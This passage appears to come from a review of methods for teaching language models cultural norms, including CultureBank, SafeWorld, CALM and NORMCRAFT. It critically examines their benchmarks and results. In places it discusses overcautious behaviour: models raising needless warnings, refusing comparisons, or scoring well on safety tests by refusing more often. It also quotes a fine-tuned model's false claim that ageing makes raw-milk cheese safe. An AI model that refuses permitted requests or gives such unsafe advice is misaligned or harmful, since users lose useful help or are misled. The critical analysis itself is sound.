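Suppose, for illustration, that the judges catch 80 percent of real violations and wrongly flag 4 percent of acceptable responses. Gemini's reported rate of 22 percent would then mean a true rate of about 24 percent, GPT-4o's 15 percent would mean about 14 percent, and Claude's 4 percent would mean zero, because all of its flagged responses would be false alarms.

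The ranking of the models is more reliable than the rates themselves. If the judges make the same errors on all three models, and flag real violations more often than acceptable responses, a higher reported rate means a higher true rate. The judges would need a strong bias for or against one model's style to reverse Gemini's large lead over Claude. Claude's 3-point rise when the country is named could easily come from the judges' errors or from chance variation between single responses.

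Mistakes in the third step can also hide violations. If the first judge doesn't identify the norm about leaving food as relevant to a question about dinner in Cairo, the second judge isn't given that norm and cannot check for violations of it.

The control prompts could have helped estimate false alarms, because responses to questions that don't involve the norm should rarely break it, but the paper doesn't report a separate rate for these prompts. Having people from a few of the countries label several hundred responses would give better estimates of both kinds of error.

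A model can have a low violation rate without applying norms well. A chatbot that answered every question about dinner with "customs vary, so follow your host's lead" would break almost no norms, but it wouldn't tell a traveller to Egypt that she should leave some food on her plate.

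## Training models on recorded norms

Developers can also use a norm bank to change how a model behaves. They can put the norms in the model's prompt, use them to train a second model that guides the first, or train the model itself on them. The improvement may not extend to norms, cultures and tasks missing from the training data, and training can unintentionally change other behaviour. As with NormBank and the fine-tuned Llama 3, a gain on another test may come from practice with similar questions rather than knowledge of the norms.

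### Rules that guide a reply or an action

Chatbots in 2022 tended to agree with whatever a user told them. When a user wrote "I saw someone overdose and didn't tell anyone", GPT-3 and two other models condoned it. *ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu et al., 2022) introduced a dataset of 58,000 dialogues to teach chatbots to push back. GPT-3 played the speaker who says something troubling, so that people didn't have to write toxic remarks. Its opening lines came from situations in Social Chemistry 101 and two other datasets. Crowd workers played the other speaker. For each reply, they chose or wrote one or two rules of thumb, such as "you should look out for others", and then wrote a response that steered the first speaker towards them.

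The team trained two models on these dialogues. Canary labels how much caution a conversation needs and generates the rules of thumb that apply. Prost generates the reply, and one version also generates the rule behind the reply. Prost's replies were more socially acceptable than those of other models of the time, even in conversations from outside the dataset. Canary's rules also made the replies of ordinary language models more prosocial without any further training.

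The Canary result is more useful in practice because Canary keeps the norms outside the chatbot. When norms change, developers can update Canary without changing the chatbot. But Canary learned its rules from crowd workers, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such rules may favour majority opinion at the expense of marginalised groups.

Norms can also restrain what a program does. In a text-based game, the player types an action and the game describes what happens next. An agent that learns only to score points will steal or hurt someone if that earns points. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces an agent called GALAD for Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 such games with labels for thousands of morally significant moments. GALAD uses a language model trained on social norms to limit its choices to actions that are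 acceptable in the situation. It did less harm than agents built with earlier methods and played slightly better. The agent still plays for points, so it can still take any harmful action that the language model fails to filter out.

Both methods teach the norms of a majority. *Contextualizing Language Models for Norms Diverging from Social Majority* (Kiehne, Kroll and Balke, 2022) instead uses deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, to adapt the training data in Moral Stories to norms that depart from the mainstream. It also recasts moral judgment as an entailment task in which the norm is part of the input, so someone can change the norm, and the model has to read it instead of relying on the most common opinion.

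### How CultureBank turns comments into norms

People often describe a custom when it surprises them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CultureBank*, collected 720,000 English comments on TikTok posts with the hashtags "#cultureshock" and "#culturaldifference", and processed them in six steps:

1. A small classifier, which is right 79 percent of the time, selects the comments about culture. About 400,000 remain.
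2. Llama 2 70B extracts each custom into a set of fields, with 82 percent accuracy.
3. An optional program turns negative statements into positive ones. "Japanese people do not tip", with which the comment agrees, becomes "Japanese people tip", with which it disagrees.
4. A clustering program groups descriptions of the same custom and drops any group with fewer than five.
5. Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, condenses each group into one entry. The team had fine-tuned it on 1,000 summaries by GPT-4.
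6. Automatic filters and human reviewers remove offensive content and personal information.

This produced 11,754 entries on 730 cultural groups. A slightly different process produced another 11,236 entries from Reddit. The entries' fields are based partly on NormBank's scheme.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Cultural group | Californian, Asian American, international student |
| Context | In France; at a 4th of July celebration |
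| Goal | To celebrate |
| Actor | Customers |
| Recipient | Service staff |
| Relation | Parents to children; among friends |
| Actor's behaviour | Tip to express gratitude |
| Recipient's behaviour | Respond with thanks |
| Other description | Bangkok is known for its chaotic traffic |
| Topic | Cultural exchange |
| Agreement | 0.6 |

The agreement field, the main addition to earlier banks, gives the fraction of comments in a group that agree with the custom. The Norwegian habit of eating sweets only on Saturdays scores 0.8, and the statement that customers in Australia do not usually tip scores 0.5. A bank with one verdict per action would not show this disagreement.

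However, the number can rest on as few as five comments, and the commenters need not belong to the culture they describe, so it is not a poll of that culture. The 0.5 for Australia could mean that Australians disagree, that restaurants differ, or that half the comments came from tourists. The number is also ambiguous because Llama 2's instructions are to judge whether a comment treats the behaviour as a norm or a taboo, which differs from whether the commenter agrees with the description.

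Rewriting negative statements as positive ones can also garble an entry. One entry, written out as a paragraph, says that customers in Japan customarily try to tip, that people there consider this rude, and that the practice is highly controversial. A low agreement score on "Japanese people tip" would explain this odd result. A model trained on this paragraph could learn that customers in Japan usually try to tip.

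Four people checked 200 of the TikTok entries. They could trace 93 percent of the customs to some source online and found 85 percent meaningful. Shi and colleagues tested whether customs could be traced rather than whether they were true because personal accounts are hard to verify. They warn that people mostly post about customs that shock them, so the bank may overstate differences and reinforce stereotypes.

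### What training on CultureBank changed

The team trained models in two stages. First, it trained a model on 9,402 entries, each rewritten as a short paragraph. It then took 2,000 questions that the model had answered badly and generated better answers by giving the model the relevant entry. The team used these answers for either supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on them directly, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse.

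The main test turns an entry into a realistic request for advice that doesn't mention any norm, such as a traveller asking how to thank waiters in Japan. GPT-4 then estimates the probability that the model's answer implies the recorded custom. The table shows the average on 1,169 entries that the team kept out of training, along with scores on two outside tests. CALI is the test of American and Indian inferences. GlobalOpinionQA compares a model's answers to survey questions with the answers people gave in each country. All scores are out of 100.

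| Model | CultureBank questions | CALI, US labels | CALI, Indian labels | GlobalOpinionQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62.5 | 39.2 | 39.5 | 83.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, supervised | 64.7 | 39.2 | 39.6 | 85.4 |
| Mixtral | 66.9 | 59.9 | 60.8 | 79.5 |
| Mixtral, supervised | 67.5 | 61.5 | 61.3 | 81.8 |
| Mixtral, DPO | 68.7 | 56.3 | 55.4 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4 | 66.1 | 80.0 | 72.0 | not tested |

The gains on CultureBank's own questions are small, but they extend to customs the model was not trained on. Transfer to CALI is much weaker. Llama 2's scores barely changed, and the DPO version of Mixtral, which improved most on CultureBank, lost 3.6 points on the American labels and 5.4 on the Indian ones. Learning to mention customs in advice apparently did not teach it to use norms when interpreting a sentence. Shi and colleagues conclude that their fine-tuned models beat the originals on both outside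 tests, but the DPO version did worse than the original on CALI.

Two people also compared 50 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote each one. They judged the DPO version more culturally aware than the original Mixtral in 36 percent of cases, equal in 49 percent, and worse in the remaining 15 percent. The researchers say the comparisons were hard, partly because the judges did not belong to the cultures in question.

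The fine-tuned models also wrote shorter and more specific answers, which was not always an improvement. In one example, a health-conscious traveller asks how to enjoy European dairy products safely. The fine-tuned model suggests French raw-milk cheese and claims that ageing eliminates any harmful bacteria, although ageing does not reliably do so. GPT-4 gives generic tips, but one of them is to check that dairy products are pasteurised. The paper presents this pair to show that its model is more culturally specific. The model's answer is more specific, but it is also less safe. A test that only checks whether an answer implies the custom would not detect this.

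### Training on better and worse answers

In China, a green hat suggests that the wearer's partner is unfaithful, so it makes an insulting gift. *SafeWorld* (Yin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) treats advice that would lead a user to make this kind of mistake, or to break a local law, as a safety problem. Its database contains 7,447 norms and 6,652 laws and policies from 50 countries, some specific to a region or ethnic group. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the entries. Models with web search checked them first, followed by human annotators from different countries.

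Statements about laws can also be wrong, though laws seem easier to verify than customs. As an example of regional variation, the paper says that India's national law prohibits cow slaughter while some states, such as West Bengal, allow it. But India has no national ban and leaves the matter to the states.

The test has 2,342 queries of four types, and a model must recognise which kind of response each needs. The examples here are illustrative.

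| Query type | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Specific answer | A user in Beijing plans to give a friend a green hat | Warn the user and name the norm |
| Comprehensive answer | The same plan, with no country named | Cover the places where it would offend |
| Refusal | A user asks whether Chinese or American customs are better | Decline to compare them |
| Direct answer | A user in Beijing plans to give a friend tea | Help, with no warning |

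The last type detects models that raise alarms for no reason. The refusal type is more debatable because people, such as students of comparative law, have good reasons to compare two countries' customs or laws.

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Zephyr with DPO on about 45,700 pairs of answers. In about 26,400 pairs, the worse answer cites the right norm but gives the wrong kind of response, for example by helping with the green hat and adding no warning. In the others, the worse answer is the right kind of response but cites a false norm, such as that green hats offend the elderly. For a query Q with better answer A⁺ and worse answer A⁻, DPO minimises

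loss = −log σ( β [ log( p(A⁺|Q) / p₀(A⁺|Q) ) − log( p(A⁻|Q) / p₀(A⁻|Q) ) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, and p₀ is the probability before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β scales the comparison. At the start, p equals p₀ and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the better answer and halving that of the worse one lowers the loss to about 0.22.

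The evaluation uses four scores between 0 and 1. Coverage (recall) is the share of the norms recorded for the query that the response mentions. Faithfulness (precision) is the share of the norms mentioned in the response that are recorded for the query. Factuality is the share of the norms mentioned in the response that a model with web search can confirm. The last score is the share of responses of the right type.

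| Model | Coverage | Faithfulness | Factuality | Right type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr before training | 0.167 | 0.088 | 0.521 | 0.278 |
| Zephyr trained on all pairs | 0.521 | 0.149 | 0.628 | 0.473 |
| Trained only on false-norm pairs | 0.366 | 0.096 | 0.676 | 0.392 |
| Trained only on wrong-response pairs | 0.469 | 0.164 | 0.564 | 0.516 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.380 | 0.162 | 0.617 | 0.285 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, shown the right norms | 0.507 | 0.347 | 0.568 | 0.332 |

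Training improved Zephyr on every score. Yin and colleagues also claim that the trained model surpassed GPT-4 Turbo in all dimensions, but its faithfulness was slightly lower than GPT-4 Turbo's. Its answers include many norms, which raises coverage, but only about 15 percent of those norms are the recorded ones. A user who asks about one gift may therefore have to read several unrelated warnings.

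Zephyr's large gain in choosing the right type of response should be discounted somewhat, because part of it comes from learning the benchmark's conventions. Zephyr was trained on these four types, while the other models had no training in when the benchmark calls for a warning or a refusal. By the paper's counts, about 31 percent of the queries call for a direct answer, so a model that always answered directly would score higher than GPT-4 Turbo did.

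Of the two partial versions, the one trained on pairs with a false norm improved factuality more, and the one trained on pairs with the wrong response was better at choosing the right type. The version trained on both kinds of pairs did slightly worse on each measure than the better partial version.

The team removed training queries about any norm that appears in the test, so the gains extend to norms the model wasn't trained on, though these came from the same 50 countries and the same database. Scores on MMLU and HellaSwag, which test general knowledge and common sense, hardly changed. The share of harmless responses rose from 59 to 97 percent on one general safety test and from 74 to 80 percent on another. A model that refused more often would also score higher on these safety tests, but people from nine countries preferred the trained model to GPT-4o for helpfulness as well as harmlessness,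 by 18 to 20 points. That comparison used queries from SafeWorld, so it is weak evidence about ordinary requests.

### Norms in the prompt or in the parameters

*Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and Sang, 2025) used the World Values Survey to compare showing a model a norm with training the model on it. Its method, CNCA, gives a model five survey questions on a topic, along with the answer most people in a country chose for each, and asks it to state the norms behind those answers. Given American answers about religion, for example, a model derived the norm that most Americans believe in life after death, then condensed this and similar norms into a broader statement about the place of religion in American life.

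The researchers put these norms into the prompt and had the model answer the remaining questions on the topic as a person from that country. The score is

score = 100 × (1 − distance between the model's answers and the majority's / largest possible distance)

They also tried to build the norms into the model. They gave a model the question, the majority's answer and the norm, and had it write reasoning that led to the answer. They then fine-tuned the model on the question, reasoning and answer, leaving out the norm so that the model would learn to bring it up on its own. After that, they ran a round of DPO. The table gives average scores over 18 countries for a 14-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers.

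| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No help | 65.55 |
| Prompt includes survey questions with answers | 67.21 |
| Prompt includes norms that the model wrote from the topic alone | 66.40 |
| Prompt includes norms from the most common answers | 68.24 |
| Prompt includes norms from all answers in order of popularity | 65.94 |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 65.99 |
| Fine-tuning on answers and reasoning | 66.20 |
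| Fine-tuning on norm-based reasoning, then DPO | 66.90 |

The best prompt gained 2.69 points and the best training gained 1.35. The prompt had an advantage because it supplied the norms for the exact topic, while the trained model had to rely on what it had learned from 65 questions per country. Training removes the need to find and insert the norms each time, but here it improved accuracy less than prompting did. All the gains are small, and they were measured on new questions about topics and countries the model had already seen.

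For a test less closely related to the training, the team used CDEval, which measures broad cultural tendencies such as individualism through two-option questions. The version trained with DPO scored highest, averaging 60.5 across four countries. Without DPO, norm-based reasoning scored slightly lower than reasoning that mentioned no norms, so the norms themselves may have contributed little.

Wang and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that reasoning models make better use of norms than ordinary ones. Norms raised the score of the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from 65.55 to 68.24, and that of an ordinary model built from the same base from 66.56 to 68.86. The reasoning model gained slightly more but still scored lower.

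Closer agreement with a majority can also mean losing an empathetic answer, as one of their examples shows. When asked to answer as an American whether it would object to having drug addicts as neighbours, the original model said no and reasoned from empathy. The trained model said yes, citing American norms about health and safety, and matched the survey. The second answer is a better prediction of what Americans think, but developers may have wanted the empathy. Tests on survey questions cannot show whether the change also affects how the model talks to someone with an addiction.

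### A separate adapter for each culture

The same gesture can require opposite answers in different places. The "OK" hand sign means "fine" in the United States but is offensive in Turkey, and a model that trains on both facts may mix them up. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, try to avoid this with CultureManager, which keeps the training for each culture apart. It works in four steps:

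1. GPT-4o writes web searches about a culture, some of them on a particular task, such as detecting hate speech.
2. A search program retrieves and summarises pages, and GPT-4o turns the summaries into about 1,000 labelled examples per culture in the format of the task.
3. The team trains an adapter for each culture. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters, and the original model's parameters stay fixed.
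4. When a text arrives, the model itself picks the most relevant culture from a list, and the program switches on that adapter. If the model picks "Others", no adapter is used.

The abstract mentions ten national cultures, but the experiments cover five, with two tasks for each. The table shows average F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B. The third column is for CultureLLM, an earlier method that trains on an expanded set of survey answers from a single culture.

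| Culture | Original model | Prompt about the culture | CultureLLM | CultureManager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31.0 | 56.3 | 49.7 | 57.2 |
| Bengali | 48.2 | 49.3 | 46.3 | 51.5 |
| Chinese | 30.0 | 27.6 | 31.8 | 49.6 |
| Spanish | 48.4 | 52.6 | 53.4 | 54.7 |
| Turkish | 44.1 | 57.4 | 58.5 | 61.7 |

CultureManager leads in every row, but it is unclear how much of the gain is cultural. Its training examples copy the test's format, while the survey answers do not. Two of the ten tasks are spam detection, where culture matters little, and the F1 on Chinese spam rose by 20 points. The model may have learned mainly how to do the task. For Arabic, a prompt achieved nearly the same result without training.

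The case for separate adapters is also weaker than it looks. Scores fell when Zhang and colleagues trained one model on the examples for all five cultures, and they attribute the drop to interference between cultures. But each culture had its own tasks, so the model also had to learn ten tasks at once, which could explain the drop too. CultureLLM gives a cleaner comparison because it uses the same survey format for every culture. In that study, training one model on all five cultures raised the average score for Arabic, Bengali and Chinese and lowered it for Spanish and Turkish.

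CultureManager needs a new adapter for each new culture and prepares a model for tasks the developers already have in mind, but adding an adapter cannot damage the original model, which still handles everything the router marks as "Others". The router chose the right culture more than 95 percent of the time on most tasks. However, many of the texts were in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Spanish or Turkish, so the language often revealed the culture. An English question from a Turkish family in Germany would be harder, and the team did not test cases that involve several cultures. No one checked the synthetic examples by hand.

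With Llama 3.3 70B, the benefit depended on the culture. The Arabic average rose only from 65.1 to 67.6, while the Bengali average rose from 33.0 to 50.7. Before cultural training, the larger model scored far higher than the smaller one on Arabic but lower on Bengali, so a bigger model does not always remove the need for such training.

### Building culture into the model's processing

*CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds new components to a model. It converts a text into three internal representations, capturing what the text asks for, its explicit cultural markers (such as idioms and titles), and its implicit ones (such as tone and formality). Training moves the cultural representations of similar texts from the same culture closer together and those from different cultures further apart. Smaller networks then process and combine the representations. CALM estimates which culture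 its answer reflects, and if this differs too much from the culture it detected in the input, it revises its cultural representation and answers again.

On CultureAtlas, the true-or-false test drawn from Wikipedia, CALM reached an F1 of 89.1. The CALM paper lists the same scores for older models as Fung and colleagues, except that it attributes the highest, 93.1, to GPT-4 instead of ChatGPT. CALM therefore scores lower than a much older commercial model. The open models it beats, such as Vicuna, are also old and less than half its size.

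CALM uses Qwen3-32B, a far more capable model than Vicuna, so the informative comparison would be with Qwen3-32B alone, trained on the same data, which the main results do not include. Shen and colleagues argue that the design matters more than the size of the model, but CALM's F1 rose from 76.8 with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 81.2 with the 14-billion version and 89.1 with the 32-billion version. Removing the components that align and combine the cultural representations lowered the score to 80.1, and removing the self-check lowered it to 85.3. These drops show that the finished system depends on those components, but not that it would outperform a plain Qwen3-32B fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

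CALM also beat the listed models on tests of hate speech, social stereotypes and human values. On hate speech, it averaged 83.7 percent accuracy across five English-speaking countries, compared with 78.2 percent for GPT-4. The team seems to have trained CALM separately for each test. If so, the results show that the design suits several tasks, but not that what a model learns about norms in one task carries over to another. All four tests involve classifying text or comparing representations of it, so they don't show whether CALM would give a traveller better advice.

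## Inferring the norm before answering

Only the developer can fine-tune many commercial models, and fine-tuning must be repeated for each new model. Another option is to leave the model unchanged and give it the relevant norm along with the question, as Canary did with rules of thumb in 2022. The difficulty is finding the right norm. The model can try to infer it, a search program can look it up, or a second model can write it.

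### Reasoning towards a norm

Anthropological Prompting instructs a model to reason like an anthropologist before it answers. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer World Values Survey questions as real participants from Egypt. They gave the model details such as each person's region, age, education and social class. The prompt told it to consider the views of insiders and outsiders to the culture, and the person's circumstances and experiences.

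GPT-3.5 exactly matched the participants' answers 28.4 percent of the time, up from 24.4 percent. With partial credit for near misses, its score rose from 48.3 to 51.0. The scores are low partly because the team left out questions that an Egyptian and an American with the same demographic profile answered the same way.

The standard prompt let the model reply only with an option's number, so the gain may come simply from reasoning before answering. Asking in Arabic instead of English, without the anthropological prompt, raised exact matches by a similar amount, from 23.4 to 28.6 percent. The team tested Anthropological Prompting only with GPT-3.5 and the Egyptian survey.

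### Looking a norm up

A model can't infer a custom it has never encountered, but a program can search for relevant text and add it to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

*ValuesRAG* (Seo, Yuan and Bu, 2025) predicts how a person would answer a question by retrieving summaries of the values of demographically similar people. A language model first summarises the values and demographic details of each of the 97,221 respondents to the World Values Survey. The program then finds the 100 respondents whose demographic details are most similar to the new person's, and a second model narrows these down to three. The answering model reads the summaries of these three respondents' values and infers the new person's answer.

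On six regional surveys, GPT-4o mini averaged 62.0 percent accuracy with this method, compared with 57.6 percent when it had only the person's demographic details and 49.7 percent with no help. The team recorded only which side of the scale's midpoint each answer fell on, so random guessing would score 50 percent. Retrieving ten summaries instead of three lowered accuracy to 60.7 percent, probably because the extra people were less similar to the person in question.

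The summaries also describe what three people value, which is different from what their neighbours expect of them. Someone may see nothing wrong with premarital sex and still know that their community disapproves, and advice about behaviour often depends on the community's view.

Retrieval depends on what the store contains. *CORAL* (2026) argues that rewording or translating a query doesn't help if the relevant evidence is missing, or if sources with a global outlook crowd it out. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025) compares a fixed knowledge base with web search. On questions about everyday life in Ethiopia, Gemini scored 74.2 percent with web search, 62.9 percent with the best knowledge-base method and 60.3 percent with neither. But on the full set of questions, GPT did better with the knowledge base than with web search.

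Even a norm bank built for the test may help little. When Yin and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo norms retrieved from SafeWorld's own data, its coverage of the reference norms rose only from 0.380 to 0.407. Given the exact norms, it still covered about half, so finding the right norm was only part of the problem.

### A second model that writes the norm

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, train one model to write the norm and leave the answering model unchanged. They call the first model the generator, G, and the second the responder, R. For an input x, the system computes

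n̂ = G_θ( P^G(x) )

ŷ = R_φ( P^R(x, n̂) )

Here n̂ is the generated norm or norms and ŷ is the final answer. P^G and P^R are the prompts that present the input to the generator and the responder. Training changes only the generator's parameters, θ, while the responder's parameters, φ, stay fixed. In the main experiments, the generator is Qwen3.5-9B and the responder is the smaller Qwen3.5-4B.

The paper opens with the example of a request for advice about sunscreen. To follow it through both steps, suppose a traveller asks which sunscreen to pack for a week in Oman. The country and the norm are illustrative.

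1. The generator reads the question with an instruction to supply cultural knowledge and leave the answering to another model. It writes that people in Oman expect visitors to cover their shoulders and knees in public.
2. The responder reads the question and the norm, with a warning that the norm may be incomplete or wrong. It recommends a sunscreen and adds that loose clothing covering the shoulders and knees would suit both the sun and local custom.

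Without the norm, the same responder would discuss only sunscreen. The traveller didn't ask about clothes, so the generator has to infer from a question about sun that dress norms are also relevant.

This norm has exceptions. For example, the advice about clothing may not apply if the traveller plans to stay on a hotel's private beach. Either the generator has to include that exception or the responder has to detect it.

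### One norm in three scenes

The training norms come from PACT, which draws them from NormAd and CultureAtlas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned them into short scenes of three kinds. With the Egyptian norm about leaving a little food, the scenes could be as follows:

- **The act is still to come:** a guest in Cairo has a few bites left and wonders whether to finish them.
- **The act keeps the norm:** the guest leaves the last few bites.
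- **The act breaks the norm:** the guest clears the plate.

The generator should produce the same norm for all three scenes. If it treated behaviour as evidence of custom, it would conclude from the third scene that guests in Egypt clear their plates. Training on all three should teach it to separate what someone did from what people expect.

The final set has 1,290 examples from 610 norms, covering 124 countries and regions. Of these norms, 340 have all three scenes, which makes 1,020 examples. The other 270 have only a scene in which someone breaks the norm.

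For 521 of the 610 norm-breaking scenes, the target also explains the conflict. In one, a visitor in Iraq follows his host into a side room after a meal and continues the conversation there. The target states the custom of staying with the family in the main room, describes how the visitor broke it, and adds that the custom keeps conversation communal. None of the targets contains an answer to a user's question, so the generator learns only to write norms.

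Zhang and colleagues added an adapter to the 9-billion-parameter model and trained it to make the words of the target norms more likely. Training took about 37 minutes on one graphics processor. They did not train a version on only one kind of scene, so the benefit of using three kinds is unknown.

### Coverage and Faithfulness

The evaluation adapts two scores from SafeWorld. An LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, lists the claims about norms in each answer and decides which ones match the reference norm. If answer i contains nᵢ claims, of which mᵢ match, then for N answers

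Coverage = (1/N) Σ 1(mᵢ > 0)

Faithfulness = (1/N) Σ mᵢ / max(nᵢ, 1)

The function 1(mᵢ > 0) equals 1 if at least one claim matches and 0 otherwise. The maximum in the second formula avoids division by zero when an answer contains no claims. Here are the scores for three invented answers:

| Answer | Claims | Matching claims | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2/4 |
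| Second | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Coverage measures how often answers mention the reference norm at all, and Faithfulness measures how much of an answer's cultural content matches that norm. Listing many customs makes an answer more likely to mention the norm but usually lowers its Faithfulness.

Zhang and colleagues treat the reference as a single norm, so their version of Coverage scores each answer 0 or 1, whereas SafeWorld's original Coverage is the share of norms covered. They also use a different judge and only 483 of SafeWorld's queries, so their scores are not comparable with those of Yin and colleagues.

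### Results against other kinds of help

The table shows percentages for Qwen3.5-4B as the responder. "Fine-tuning" means training the responder on the generator's scenes, paired with answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote with access to the norm. "Retrieval" means giving the responder the three statements closest in meaning, out of 2,016 from the generator's training targets.

| Help for the responder | SafeWorld Coverage | SafeWorld Faithfulness | CultureBank Coverage | CultureBank Faithfulness |
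|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 31.7 | 81.3 | 17.2 |
| Its own reasoning first | 57.6 | 37.7 | 77.1 | 19.7 |
| Retrieval | 49.1 | 27.8 | 50.1 | 15.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 58.8 | 39.1 | 78.7 | 34.9 |
| NORMCRAFT | 76.8 | 53.2 | 81.6 | 28.1 |

On SafeWorld, NORMCRAFT beat fine-tuning by 18.0 points in Coverage and 14.1 in Faithfulness. On CultureBank, it hardly changed Coverage, and fine-tuning beat it by 6.8 points in Faithfulness.

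Length may explain part of the CultureBank result. An answer with one matching claim scores 1/3 on Faithfulness if it makes three claims but 1/10 if it makes ten. The CultureBank prompt set no length, and the fine-tuned responder was trained on answers of three to six sentences, so it probably wrote shorter answers. The SafeWorld prompt asked for four to eight sentences, which leaves less room for differences in length.

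Answers were worse with retrieval than with no help, so access to the training norms cannot explain NORMCRAFT's gains. But the store contained statements from only 610 norms, few of which would have fit a given query, so the result is weak evidence about retrieval from a larger bank.

The team also evaluated NORMCRAFT on 2,315 multiple-choice questions from SOCIAL, a test based on school social studies. NORMCRAFT raised the responder's accuracy from 94.0 to 97.7 percent, while fine-tuning lowered it to 83.5 percent. The fine-tuned model had learned to write paragraphs and often failed to give its choice in the required format. NORMCRAFT avoids this problem because it leaves the responder unchanged.

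### Fourteen answering models

The same generator improved both SafeWorld scores for all fourteen responders, which came from five model families and had between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters. Coverage rose by 13.5 to 36.4 points and Faithfulness by 12.4 to 26.4. These are the rounded scores for three sizes of Qwen3.5:

| Responder | Coverage alone | Coverage with generator | Faithfulness alone | Faithfulness with generator |
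|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters | 29 | 66 | 19 | 46 |
| 4 billion | 52 | 77 | 32 | 53 |
| 27 billion | 65 | 79 | 40 | 52 |

The smallest model gained the most and, with the generator's help, roughly matched the Coverage of the largest model without it. But the system also has to run the 9-billion-parameter generator, so the small model's size understates the computation needed. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the added computation or delay.

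Smaller models didn't always gain more. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the 4-billion-parameter version gained more than the 1-billion-parameter one, perhaps because the smallest model was worse at using the norm. On the SOCIAL questions, ten of eleven responders improved, but the largest Qwen model fell from 99.3 to 98.9 percent. None of the responders was a frontier model, and the Qwen results suggest that a frontier model would gain less.

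### How much the training adds

These comparisons combine the effect of having a generator with the effect of training it. To separate them, the team ran other generators with the same 4-billion-parameter responder:

| Generator | SafeWorld Coverage | SafeWorld Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 72.7 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained, shown three examples | 74.1 | 49.3 |
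| Qwen3.5-9B, trained (NORMCRAFT) | 76.8 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 74.9 | 45.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.4 | 53.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.3 | 49.4 |

The untrained generator accounts for 20.3 of NORMCRAFT's 24.4-point gain in Coverage and 11.7 of its 21.5-point gain in Faithfulness. Full training adds only 2.7 points in Coverage and 3.9 in Faithfulness over showing the generator three examples from the training set. When the judge scored the same NORMCRAFT answers a second time, the averages moved by up to 1.8 points, so the 2.7-point lead in Coverage is small. On CultureBank, the leads were larger, at 6.7 and 4.4 points.

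Human scores don't show an advantage for training. Two annotators scored answers to 50 SafeWorld queries without knowing which system had written them. The untrained generator with three examples averaged 75.0 percent on Coverage and 47.6 on Faithfulness, while the trained one averaged 73.0 and 45.8. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 14 points in favour of the untrained generator to 10 in favour of the trained one on Coverage, and from 13.0 to 9.4 on Faithfulness. Fifty queries are too few to detect a difference as small as the one on the full set, so the two results are compatible.

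The same annotators did confirm a gain over no help of 22.0 points in Coverage and 18.2 in Faithfulness, with both intervals well above zero. They also found an 18-point lead over fine-tuning in Coverage, but the interval for Faithfulness included zero. The evidence is therefore much stronger for supplying a written norm than for training a special model to write it.

Part of the gain over the responder working alone comes from a hint in the generator's prompt. In 407 of the 483 queries, somebody has broken or is about to break a norm, and for these queries the generator is told to identify the norm that the conduct violates. Neither the responder working alone nor the fine-tuned responder gets this hint, and in a real conversation nobody would know in advance that something was wrong. The hint may help explain why even an untrained generator with 0.8 billion parameters, far smaller than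 the responder, raised Coverage from 52.4 to 63.1. The comparison between generators is fairer, since they all had the same instructions.

Without any special training, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 both had higher Coverage than NORMCRAFT. Neither was shown the three examples, which might have improved their scores further. The trained generator's advantages are that anyone can run it on their own computers and that its Faithfulness is at least as good as theirs.

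That last advantage depends on 76 queries in which the user follows the norm, such as one from someone who plans to give a friend tea in Beijing. Yin and colleagues did not apply Coverage or Faithfulness to these queries, because a good answer can help without mentioning a norm. NORMCRAFT scored 45.4 on Faithfulness here, and the best commercial model scored 33.7. Without these queries, Haiku would lead NORMCRAFT by about 57 to 55.

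### What agreement with a reference leaves out

A SafeWorld answer can score well without being good advice, because the judge reads the answer and the reference norm but not the user's question. An answer that correctly described dress in Oman and then recommended a useless sunscreen would get full marks, as long as it made no other claims about norms.

Faithfulness also falls when an answer adds a true and useful custom that is missing from the reference. SafeWorld's factuality score was meant for this case, but the NORMCRAFT evaluation doesn't include it. Zhang and colleagues accept that a claim missing from the reference may be true, and that their scores don't measure benefit to users or approval by the community concerned.

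The human check has the same limitation. Annotators agreed fairly well with each other and with the judge, but they too compared answers with the reference norm. If the reference is wrong or too general, annotators and the judge can both give bad advice a high score.

### When the norm is wrong

A false norm can reach the user as confident advice. Suppose the generator wrote that visitors to Oman must cover their faces. A responder with enough knowledge of Oman might ignore this, but one with little would have no basis for rejecting it. The warning that the norm may be wrong doesn't identify which norms are wrong. The small models that gain most from the generator may also be the easiest to mislead, because they have less knowledge to check its norms against.

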